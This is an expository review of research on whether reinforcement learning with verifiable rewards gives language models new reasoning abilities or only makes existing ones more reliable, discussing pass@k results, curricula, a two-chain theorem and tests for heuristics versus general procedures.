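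Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening when it teaches a model to chain skills, which in ordinary mathematics might be solving a subproblem, checking a result and revising a plan. Many base models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. Suppose a model finds the right answer on 20% of its tries and always checks correctly. Five rounds of trying and checking would then succeed 67% of the time. Longer chains of thought are therefore more likely to earn the reward, so training makes them more common, even if the base model hardly ever writes one that long. Trying, checking and trying again is a simple procedure that works on a wide range of problems.

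### The coverage wall

On real competition problems, improving a model's component skills doesn't always lead to new solutions. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH. They gave the models 64 attempts at each test problem at several temperatures (the temperature controls how random the sampling is). When they examined the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results problem by problem, they found that GRPO made success much more reliable on problems the model already solved fairly often. It enabled the model to solve only two previously unsolved problems in the part of the training set they checked, and none in the test set. They call this limit a "coverage wall".

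They also had GPT-4.1-mini, a model from OpenAI, judge whether each answer followed a valid plan and, if so, whether it carried out the plan correctly. Even the smallest model's answers usually followed a valid plan. GRPO mostly improved execution by removing elementary mistakes and contradictions, but it did little to reduce mistakes in high-school mathematics.

This kind of improvement should multiply over the steps of a solution, yet no new test problems became solvable. One reason may be that solutions to these problems take only three or four steps on average. A model that fails a three-step problem 64 times probably has a success rate below 4.7%, which means that at least one step succeeds less than about 36% of the time. That step may depend on a fact or method the model has barely learned, in which case making fewer slips on other steps would help little. Setlur and Kumar give another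 reason. They expect only sharpening when the training data are narrow, the answers have to be short and the reward depends only on the final result, because repeating whatever has already worked is then the easiest way to earn more reward.

Qin and colleagues built a toy version of mathematics to find out when training can get a model past the limit of what it can already solve. A small model has to work out a sequence of actions from an indirect description, then apply them to a starting state using a table it has memorised. The pretraining problems also contain misleading clues, which usually match the right action in pretraining but not in the later problems. After pretraining, the model solved about 40% of new problems on the first try. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made it more reliable but only slightly increased the share of problems it could solve within 128 attempts.

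That share rose considerably more, though not to 100%, with any one of three changes: removing the misleading clues, reducing the number of possible actions, or using four times as many problems for the reinforcement learning.

At least one of these changes makes a first success easier. If a solution takes five actions, with ten options for each, random guessing succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts. With five options, it succeeds once in 3,125. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their toy problems are small enough for blind sampling to find some solutions, which it may not do in real mathematics. The result from extra training problems is more interesting, because the model must have carried something over from one problem to another. It also strengthens the suspicion that Yue and colleagues' run used too few problems.

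### From zero successes to nearly perfect scores

Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer in *ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the longer training expanded what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. But Sun and colleagues note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell how a new strategy arose. They designed a set of programming problems, DELTA, to study this under controlled conditions.

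One part of DELTA is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small new programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining. One kind of instruction reads and removes the first colour on the tape, and another adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of problems, the task is to write a program that accepts tapes containing a given colour pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

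The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has four billion parameters. It solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts each, and plain GRPO made no progress. The researchers then changed the reward:

1. In a warm-up phase, a program earned the fraction of test cases that it handled correctly, so an incomplete solution could still earn something. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test.
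2. From that point on, only programs that passed every test earned a reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% did so.
3. The success rate then shot up. By the end, the model solved all 100 test problems, which were new to it but belonged to the same family.

Researchers call this kind of delayed jump *grokking*. Sun and colleagues interpret it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The shape of the curve isn't enough to show that, because steady growth from a very low level also looks flat for a long time. A success rate that starts at 0.002% and doubles every 50 steps is only about 1% after 450 steps, but reaches about 65% after another 300. The model also wrote 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 during the plateau. If one in a thousand was correct, the model had about 350 successes to learn from. It may therefore have found the strategy long before the jump and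 then used it more and more often.

This is still the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something new. The language was unfamiliar, the base model had failed completely, and no person or stronger model supplied a solution. However, the graded reward guided the model by giving higher scores to failed programs that were closer to working. Checking only a final number can't provide that guidance.

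The warm-up doesn't always lead to a solution. On a harder family called PREPEND, the graded reward rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed all the tests. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with practice on other families. Practice on a pattern-recognition family prepared the model for HAS, but practice on a family that treats colours as binary digits did not, although the two practice families were about equally difficult.

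Two changes to training shortened the plateau. Experience replay stores correct programs and adds up to three recent ones to the group when the same problem comes up again. This made the jump come earlier but slowed the improvement after it. The second change was to show the model which tests it had failed and let it continue writing. This also led to an earlier jump, but it made training less stable, and the model often kept its original program despite the feedback.

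Sun and colleagues studied transfer with a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. The base model could already solve a few of the simplest versions, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model then did as follows:

- It solved 70–85% of new problems at the difficulty it had trained on, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up and under 10% three levels up.
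- It solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had only practised separately, such as a moving box with gravity. The base model had solved almost none.
- It solved almost none of the problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as those where the ball has to follow a perfectly repeating path.

The result on combinations supports the idea that models can build new skills from old ones, but Sun and colleagues caution that programs may be unusually easy to combine, because the model can merge two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

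Graded rewards have helped in mathematics too. Setlur and Kumar report that, in their earlier work, a model rewarded for progress at intermediate steps solved many problems that its starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A model rewarded only for final answers rarely did so.

### Easier versions and worked examples

When no graded reward is available, researchers can make the problems easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) took mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts and rewrote each in easier forms. The easiest form offers four possible answers, the next offers ten, and a third reveals part of the answer, for example by showing that the answer 101 begins with a 1. The model always has to write out the full answer. Once it gets a problem right at least half the time, it moves on to the next form, and finally to the original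 question.

With this method, accuracy on the original problems rose from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and from zero to 8.6% for a Llama model with three billion parameters. Plain GRPO left Llama at zero but raised Qwen to 6.4%, even though 64 failed attempts per problem should have left almost no successes to reward. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen may improve under almost any reward, or that rare successes had a large effect. In either case, the easier versions account for only part of Qwen's gain.

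The gains on these problems are hard to interpret because the models may have memorised some answers while practising easier versions of the same questions. Chen and colleagues treat only their other five test sets as held out. Averaged over all six sets, Qwen scored 5.0 points higher than before training. Three quarters of that gain came from the original hard problems and from GPQA, a set of science questions written as multiple choice. Practice with answer options may have helped Qwen with the multiple-choice format more than with the science. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen gained 3.3 points on each of two AIME sets, which is one problem out of 30.

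The study also shows that a model can score zero on a problem because the problem itself is faulty, in which case a better procedure wouldn't help. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen never solved, GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, classified about 3,000 as incomplete or unanswerable. Some refer to a missing figure, and others have a wrong answer in the key. Chen and colleagues kept only the 958 problems where GPT-5.4's usual answer matched the key.

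Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave their models worked examples instead. Their method has three rounds. In each round, the current model first attempts every training problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the current model learns to imitate them before training with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters this way and tested them on MATH500 and two years of the AIME.

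Averaged over models and test sets, the curriculum raised the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by half a point. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved (counting a problem once for each model that failed it), and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. After training, 350 were unsolved, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

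Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length got only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 49.8%. This could happen if the evaluation cut off long answers or failed to parse them. If so, the curriculum may have partly taught the models to finish within the limit and in the expected format.

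In this case, the solutions clearly came from the teacher, which demonstrated ones the student wasn't finding. But 20 examples per round can't teach much mathematics. They may have brought out something the models had already learned in pretraining, as a commenter on LessWrong suggested about a similar result with a thousand examples. Comparing the full method with the worked examples alone and with the GRPO stages alone would help show what each contributed.

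### When "new" and "sharper" describe one process

The two camps define a new skill differently. Yuan and colleagues count a strategy as new if it combines existing abilities to solve problems that the model previously couldn't. Yue and colleagues don't count an ability as new if the base model shows it within a large number of attempts. If training raises the success rate on each of a problem's five steps from 30% to 70%, that is sharpening, because the model could already do each step and now does so more often. It also looks like a new skill, because the complete solution was absent from most sets of 128 attempts before training and is now common.

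Whether a solution counts as new also depends on how many attempts a model is allowed. Yuan and colleagues point out that any reasonable model would eventually solve everything with unlimited attempts, and they stop at about a thousand. Chen and colleagues argue that the limit should reflect how many attempts are practical during training. That is sensible if the aim is to know which solutions training can reach, but it makes "new" depend on the available computing power, so a laboratory with a hundred times more of it would call fewer solutions new.

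For long solutions, pass@k can't settle whether reinforcement learning found a new procedure at any realistic number of samples. A base model that gets each of twenty steps right 30% of the time would produce the full solution about once in 29 billion attempts, even though it can do every step. It would be more informative for researchers to cut a solution from the trained model into steps and give the base model the problem along with all the steps before a given point. They could then sample the next step many times and count how often the base model produces the right one or an equivalent. At 30% per step, a few dozen samples at each point would be plenty, even for a twenty-step solution.

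If the base model regularly produces every step, training has made existing steps more reliable and joined them together. If it fails to produce a step in thousands of samples, even when given all the earlier steps, training has probably added something. Checking each step this way would also detect a single unlikely step that perplexity can obscure. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test when they measured success on each operation with the correct intermediate results filled in. The test would be harder to apply to real mathematics, because someone has to decide where a step begins and which steps are equivalent, and the earlier steps may themselves reveal the idea.

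The outcome would probably differ between the studies. In the string experiment, the model could handle single functions before the second stage, so the missing step was most likely passing the result of one function to the next. It is harder to guess what was missing in DELTA. The base model might have been able to write every fragment of a pattern-finding program, or it might never have produced the central loop. The same test on PREPEND, with a correct program written by a person, could help explain why partial credit led the model to a solution for one family of puzzles but not the other.

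## The view that it depends on the training problems

Yue and colleagues mostly compared models on problems that the base model could solve within a few hundred attempts. The studies that reported new skills mostly used problems that the base model almost never solved. Both sets of results could be right if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how hard the training problems are for the model.

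### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this idea with program-generated word problems, for example about the animals in a zoo. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO to train each copy of it on one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its final answer matched the true solution, which rules out most lucky guesses.

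On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which is the sharpening pattern. On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model solved problems in this range only occasionally, and Zhang and colleagues call the range its "edge of competence". The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and were harder than any in that training run.

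Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps were studying problems of different difficulty. That is plausible, although half of the result follows from the set-up. The base model already solved nearly all the problems with 2 to 10 operations when it had 128 attempts, so pass@128 could hardly rise, as with MATH500. The gains on the harder problems are more informative.

Where the edge lies depends on pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on problems of every size in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in a second kind. They then used GRPO to train it on both kinds, with up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer problems of that kind. When it made up 1%, the model improved even on problems with 20 operations. That 1% is still about 100 million tokens,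 or one for every parameter in the model.

Training on worked solutions can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the model learns to predict the text of solutions to harder problems. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using most of the compute for mid-training and a little for GRPO gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while a larger share for GRPO worked better on the hardest problems.

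### The two-chain task

These experiments show a pattern but don't explain it. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove a similar pattern mathematically for a task simple enough to analyse. The task involves two chains of numbers, each with *n* members. With *n* = 4, they might be:

$$3 \to 7 \to 1 \to 5 \qquad\qquad 8 \to 2 \to 6 \to 4$$

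The model receives the six links in an arbitrary order, such as (2,6), (7,1), (8,2), (1,5), (3,7), (6,4), followed by a starting number, say 7. It has to find the last number in the chain that contains the starting number. In this example, the answer is 5.

The model writes one number at a time, and the attempt ends as soon as it writes 5 or 4, the two chain ends. The reward is 1 for the correct end and 0 for the other. The numbers it writes before that don't affect the reward. A model that wrote numbers at random would be right about half the time.

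### Why the model has to write out steps

The strict meaning of "complexity class" matters here. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers and processes all positions within a layer in parallel, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't do more operations in sequence for a larger problem.

Computer scientists describe this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates:

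- TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input, and a gate can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are 1.
- NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input size. Each gate takes only a few inputs.

Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains more, but nobody has proved it.

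Earlier work showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers in one step. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that a solution to the two-chain task would also solve one of the hardest problems in NC¹, working out the combined result of a long series of shuffles of five objects. So if such a transformer could always find the right end in one step, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Allowing a fixed number of written steps doesn't help either, so the chain of thought has to get longer as the task's chains do.

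This rules out a general procedure that answers in one step, but it doesn't rule out a heuristic with a very high score. The theorem shows that, for each number of layers, perfect performance becomes impossible at some chain length, but it doesn't give that length. The shortfall that the proof guarantees is also too small for a test of any realistic size to detect. With chains of five, it would be about one in 29 million, and it shrinks as the chains get longer.

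### Different methods, same reward

A model with a single layer can solve the task if it can write out steps. At each step, it can look up the link that starts with the current number and write the number at the other end. Starting from 7, it writes 1 and then 5. Ran-Milo and colleagues call this *chain traversal*.

A much worse method earns nearly the same reward. Suppose the model usually moves backwards, sometimes moves forwards and almost never switches to the other chain. It wanders up and down the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. If it moves forwards 10% of the time and backwards 90%, it takes 200 steps on average, instead of two, to get from 7 to 5. The final answer is still right, and the reward doesn't depend on the number of steps.

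The difference becomes important on longer chains. Suppose the wandering model switches chains once in a million steps. With chains of four, it would almost never get the answer wrong, so, like the faulty multiplication rule, it would look perfect in tests on small problems. With chains of ten, it would need about 109 million steps to reach the end, so it would almost certainly switch first, and its answer would be no better than chance.

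One remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. When Zhang and colleagues based part of the reward on whether each step was correct, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4–5%. But the checking program must then be given the correct steps, which are easy to get for generated problems and hard to get for most others.

### What the theorems prove

Ran-Milo and colleagues found that when the reward covers only the answer, the method that training finds depends on how many of the training problems start near the end of a chain. They define the *s-simplicity mass* of a set of training problems as the probability that the starting number is at most *s* steps from the end. In the example with chains of four, if the three possible starting places are equally likely, the 1-simplicity mass is one third and the 2-simplicity mass is two thirds.

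Their positive result (Theorem 2) applies when a share *c* of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end. The remaining problems, if there are any, must start far away, beyond a fixed fraction of the chain's length. Training then reaches a point where the model takes a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε, wherever it is on the chain. The training time this needs is at most of the order of

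$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the length of the chains quadruples this limit, and halving the number of easy problems doubles it. The gap between easy and hard problems is probably needed only for the proof, since training also worked in experiments that included problems of intermediate difficulty.

The negative result (Theorem 3) covers training sets in which every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. In that case, the model's behaviour stays within ε of where it began for all training times *t* that satisfy

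$$t < \varepsilon^2 e^{\kappa n}$$

Here κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on *n*, and ε is the *total variation distance* between the models before and after training, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. The plateau in DELTA ended after about 450 steps, but this one gets exponentially longer as the chains grow.

The proofs rest on what happens when the model makes a long jump, meaning a step that changes its distance from the end by two or more. Because the two chains are interchangeable, a model that has made such a jump is equally likely to finish at either end. If *h* is the probability of at least one long jump, and *S* is the probability of finishing correctly without one, then

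$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - h)\,S + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Suppose the model makes a long jump on 30% of its steps. Even if all its other steps go forwards, it gets through two steps without a jump 49% of the time, but through twenty steps only 0.08% of the time. From a distant start, the chance of a correct answer is therefore almost exactly one half, and making forward steps slightly more likely hardly changes it. From a nearby start, the same small change clearly raises the reward, so training keeps making forward steps more likely. As jumps become rarer, the reward from distant starts begins to depend on the model's steps too.

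Half of the attempts here earn a reward, unlike in the argument about a first success, but they earn it by luck, so the rewards give no information about which steps were good. More sampling wouldn't remove this obstacle, because the theorem already assumes that training uses the exact average over all possible attempts.

### What the proofs assume

The model in the proofs is a single-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input the model uses. Training changes only the attention weights, in infinitely small steps. The other weights already encode which two numbers each link connects. The model can write only numbers, never the same one twice in a row, and it treats all numbers alike at the start of training.

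The model also has to start out more likely to take forward steps than backward ones, and with some tendency to switch chains. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe the bias toward forward steps as a minimal skill from pretraining. The theorem shows how training can strengthen a good step that the model already takes, until the model can take many of them in a row. By the standards of the previous sections, this training sharpens individual steps and may produce a new skill at the level of whole solutions.

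Several of these assumptions seem to matter little in practice. In one set of experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues started both sets of weights at tiny random values, so the model began with almost no preference for any step, and trained them using ordinary sampled attempts. When trained on problems from every starting place, the model solved 100% of test problems with chains of four and eight and 99.3% of those with chains of twelve. For chains of twelve, it used chain traversal on 94.2% of the problems.

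Ran-Milo and colleagues write that the model learns an algorithm that generalises "to examples of arbitrary complexity", but in their theorem *n* is the same in training and testing. A model for chains of twelve has symbols only for the numbers 1 to 24. It can handle starting places that didn't appear in training, up to eleven steps from the end, but the theorem doesn't cover chains of thirteen.

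Small errors also add up, so completing a whole chain reliably requires the error per step to shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. This raises the upper limit on training time from the order of *n*² to the order of *n*⁴, which still grows far more slowly than an exponential.

### Tests with language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained ordinary language models on a related task. Each problem has 15 variables with values of 0 or 1, and a shuffled list of equations that define some variables in terms of others. The equations might include *a* = 1, *b* = *a* + 1 and *c* = *a* + *b*, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The model has to find the value of one variable, and the difficulty is the length of the longest chain of equations leading to it.

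The hardest problems, Hard-15, have a chain that runs through all 15 variables. Mixed-15 is split equally among all difficulties up to that level, and Mixed-10 is split equally among those up to chains of ten variables. After 800 steps of GRPO, the models were tested on 1,000 Hard-15 problems.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-15 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
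| Mixed-15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Mixed-10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Since every answer is 0 or 1, guessing is right about 50% of the time. Training only on hard problems therefore left both models at chance level, and seems to have failed. Groups of identical rewards can't have been the cause, because with eight guesses per problem, fewer than 1% of groups would be all right or all wrong, so nearly every group produced an update. But those updates reinforced lucky guesses, much as in the theorem.

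The benefit of mixed problems depends on which levels are included, not just on variety. Training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. The problems didn't have to be ordered by difficulty, presumably because the model learns from the easy ones first.

The Mixed-10 results are good evidence that a model can do well on problems harder than any it trained on. But no test problem had more than 15 variables, the number in every training problem, so the models were never tested on a longer list of equations. Ran-Milo and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 examine 100 correct solutions to a simpler version with a single chain. It found that 98 of them traced the chain back to a known value and then calculated forwards. This suggests that the trained model usually follows a sensible method when it succeeds, though the sample leaves out its failures.

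Another experiment started from the small model that Zhang and colleagues had pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Accuracy on 197 test problems with exactly 20 operations was 43.15% after training only on 20-operation problems, 84.77% after training on a mix of 10 to 20 operations, and 78.68% after training on a mix of 10 to 17. The easiest problems in both mixes were at the top of the model's pretraining range, so the result fits the idea of an edge of competence.

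These percentages are harder to interpret than Qwen's because they are pass@128 scores and the program checked only the final answer. If all the problems were equally hard, a model that was right once in 227 attempts would score 43%, and one that was right once in 68 would score 85%. The lower score might include many lucky guesses, though it doesn't show that the model learned nothing, and the higher score doesn't show that the model can reliably solve problems with 20 operations. The mixed training clearly helped, but the Qwen and Llama results are much stronger evidence that it can teach a dependable method.

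### When the problems are too hard for the model

Whether a problem is too hard depends on the model. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions about probability. Each question describes ten yes-or-no variables, which of them influence which, and all the relevant probabilities. There are three kinds of question:

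- An association question asks how likely one variable is to be true, given the observed value of another.
- An intervention question asks how likely it would be if somebody set the other variable to a given value.
- A counterfactual question asks how likely it would have been if somebody had set a variable differently, given what actually happened.

The general method is to *marginalise*, which means summing over the possible values of the variables that the question doesn't ask about. Models of all sizes tried to do this before training. GRPO made the two larger models more likely to do it in stages, removing one or two variables at a time, particularly on harder questions. They also made fewer mistakes when applying the rules of probability.

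The smallest model rarely succeeded when it tried to marginalise. After GRPO, it mostly stopped trying and gave an answer without any calculation. Lu and colleagues suggest that it stopped because it had failed so often. The reward may also have contributed, because a fifth of it depended only on giving an answer in the right format. In this case, reinforcement learning led the model to guess instead of using a general procedure that it carried out badly.

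No model learned the standard method for counterfactual questions, which requires setting up a second copy of the diagram for the imagined situation. Lu and colleagues found no attempt at this in the solutions they read, from either before or after training. Explaining the method in the prompt barely changed accuracy, so the models probably also lacked the skills to carry it out.

The study compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from the correct answers. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, GRPO did better on association and intervention questions, but it did worse on counterfactual questions and with the smallest model. But the supervised models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the comparison partly measures the value of a chain of thought. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model did better on association and intervention questions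 when it reasoned than the fine-tuned version did without reasoning.

### Why easy problems alone may not be enough

If a model learns nothing from hard problems at first, it could be trained only on easy ones. The theorem allows this, since the share *c* of easy problems can be 100%. In the two-chain experiments, a model for chains of twelve trained only on problems that started at most four steps from the end, and then solved every test problem, including those that started eleven steps away.

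In a footnote, Ran-Milo and colleagues report that training the larger models only on very simple examples also failed to teach them to solve the hardest ones. This is a significant difference between the theorem and practice.

This is probably because the model in the theorem can't learn a method that works only on easy problems. Three numbers determine its behaviour everywhere on the chain, so if it learns to step forwards near the end, it also learns to step forwards far from the end. A language model has many more options. If the answer is only one equation away from a known value, it can find the answer without tracing a chain and still earn the full reward. The theorem shows that training can produce an efficient procedure rather than a wasteful one, but it leaves out the heuristics that make high scores on a limited range hard to interpret.

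In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) also compared easy training sets with mixed ones. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 100, 200 or 500 problems of three types: counting numbers that meet certain conditions, answering questions about networks of nodes and links, and tracking objects that move on a grid. They set the difficulty levels by giving the problems to ten other models. The easy sets contained only problems that at least two thirds of those models had solved, while the mixed sets had equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. All the tests used problems of mixed difficulty.

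| Task and training set | No training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Networks, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Networks, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

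Bauer and colleagues say in their summary that models trained on easier problems can generalise to harder ones. Their breakdown of the counting results contradicts this, since models trained on easy problems did well on easy questions but failed on harder ones. The grid results fit the claim better, because training on easy problems roughly doubled overall accuracy and helped with every type of question.

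The study's claim that mixed training can be five times as efficient comes from the counting task, where 100 mixed problems worked as well as 500 easy ones. But 500 mixed problems worked less well than 100. All the counting runs lasted 300 steps, so a model with more problems practised each one less often. The reward also deducted points for using more than five reasoning steps, although some problems need as many as seven. This may have made the models less likely to write out the longer solutions that harder problems require.

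On the network task, by contrast, training on easy problems gave slightly better results than training on a mix of difficulties, although neither helped much on medium or hard questions. The main obstacle was that larger networks led to longer answers, which often hit the limit of 2,048 tokens before the model had finished. Training on a mix of difficulties can't help if the model has no room to write out the solution. Bauer and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

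The studies suggest that training works best when some problems are easy enough that success reflects good steps, and others are hard enough that shortcuts fail. The easy problems must also require the same kind of step as the hard ones. This is true of the two chains by design and largely true of the equations, but not of factoring. Trial division, which tries each possible factor in turn, is fully general and solves small cases, but it could require about 10^50 divisions for a 100-digit number. The faster methods rely on other mathematical ideas, and a model that already earns full reward on small numbers by trial division would get no more reward for finding them.

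## How to tell a general procedure from a set of heuristics

Very different methods can earn almost the same reward, as in the two-chain task, so high accuracy within the training range doesn't show which one a model has learned. To find out, researchers have checked whole solutions instead of final answers, tested models on harder problems, sorted the models' written reasoning by strategy, examined the networks' internal states, changed the rules of familiar problems, and studied learning curves. Each test can expose some heuristics but miss others.

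### Right answers from wrong solutions

An answer often contains much less information than the solution behind it. For example, the longest increasing subsequence of a row of numbers is the longest series of rising numbers that one can pick out from left to right. In the row 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606, so its length is 3. For a row of 5 to 16 numbers, the length is always a small whole number, so a model can often guess it without finding the subsequence.

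In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used this problem and another, scheduling as many activities as possible without overlap. Both have exact methods. The one for scheduling is to sort the activities by finishing time and repeatedly take the next one that doesn't clash with those already chosen. Each instance had a single best solution, so a program could check the exact list as well as its length. Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on problems of different lengths from those in training.

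When the reward depended only on the length, the model learned to produce better schedules but still rarely found the right subsequences. In scheduling, its most common answer over 256 attempts was right for about 68% of the test problems, up from 24%, and its most common schedule was exactly right for 34%, up from 0.4%. In the subsequence task, it also got more lengths right, but it stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. A small reward for keeping the reasoning brought longer answers back, but nearly all of them contained Python code that the model never worked through, and most of the subsequences were still wrong. Rewarding the exact subsequence raised the share of problems for which the most common subsequence was right from about 8% to about 40%. The model could therefore learn a better method, but rewarding lengths alone did not lead to it.

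A correct schedule doesn't show that the model used the method it wrote down. Half of the prompts included a hint describing the standard method, and the trained models often began by listing the activities in order of finishing time. After training on exact schedules, the models found the right schedule for well over half of the problems, but the sorted list was fully correct only about 2% of the time. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the list does not reliably determine the schedule. The test is strict, though, because one misplaced activity makes the list wrong even if it doesn't affect the schedule. When only the sorted list was rewarded, the model gave the list as its schedule, and after 30 updates with this reward, it could no longer learn from the ordinary one.

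They also looked for heuristics behind the subsequence answers by fitting a statistical model to predict the length the language model would give. The predictions used features of the row, such as how many numbers it has and how often a number is larger than the one before. These features explained almost none of the variation in the base model's answers, but 74–87% of it after training. This is weaker evidence of heuristics than it seems, because the answers of a model that always found the true length would also be predictable from such features. Some of the features come from patience sorting, an exact method for this problem. The model trained on exact subsequences was also slightly more predictable than the one trained on lengths alone, although it found the subsequence far more often. Predicting the model's mistakes would be more informative, since a heuristic should keep failing on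 the same kinds of row.

### When a learned strategy disappears

A model can also have a sound method and fail to use it. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the source code of a function *f* and an output *y*, and asked for several different inputs *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*. The inputs and outputs are strings of digits. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next one, pairing the last digit with the first. For the output 22, the solutions include 20, 31 and 42.

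They wrote 24 functions that give the same output for several inputs, used 18 for training and held out the other six. The 50,000 training problems had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two solutions. The basic test had the same format but used the held-out functions. There were also four harder tests with 1,024 problems each:

- More Answers asked for three to six solutions.
- Longer Outputs used outputs of six to ten digits.
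- A combined test had longer outputs and asked for more solutions.
- Length Change used new functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input, which never happened in training.

The task suits this purpose because models solve it in two ways that are easy to tell apart. In *derivation*, the model works backwards from the output, choosing a digit or two freely and calculating the others. In *enumeration*, it guesses complete inputs and checks them one by one. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 samples.

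After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 91% on the basic test and used derivation in 85% of its answers. On the three harder sets other than More Answers, it used derivation less than half the time. Accuracy was still above 80% on More Answers but only 6% on Length Change. In most failures, the model kept listing candidates until it reached the token limit.

The basic test didn't reveal this, even though it used functions the model had never seen and most of the answers showed a sensible method. Testing a model on held-out problems of the same difficulty, and even reading its reasoning, therefore can't show whether it will keep using its method outside the training range.

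Pang and Wang then trained a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with only one solution. A typical function in the new problems reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. Having a single solution makes these problems less like the harder tests than the original problems are. The second model did about as well as the first on the basic test but used derivation far more on the harder sets. On Length Change, averaged over three training runs, the share of answers that used derivation rose from 48% to 93%, and accuracy rose from 5% to 22%.

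Most of the second model's attempts on Length Change still failed, so choosing the right strategy was not enough. Choosing it more often also can't explain the whole improvement. Even if all of the first model's successes came from derivation, it succeeded in only about 11% of the answers where it used that method. At that rate, using derivation 93% of the time would give an accuracy of about 10%. The second model must therefore also have carried out the method better. The one-solution problems may have helped by giving it practice in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock, which the Length Change functions also require.

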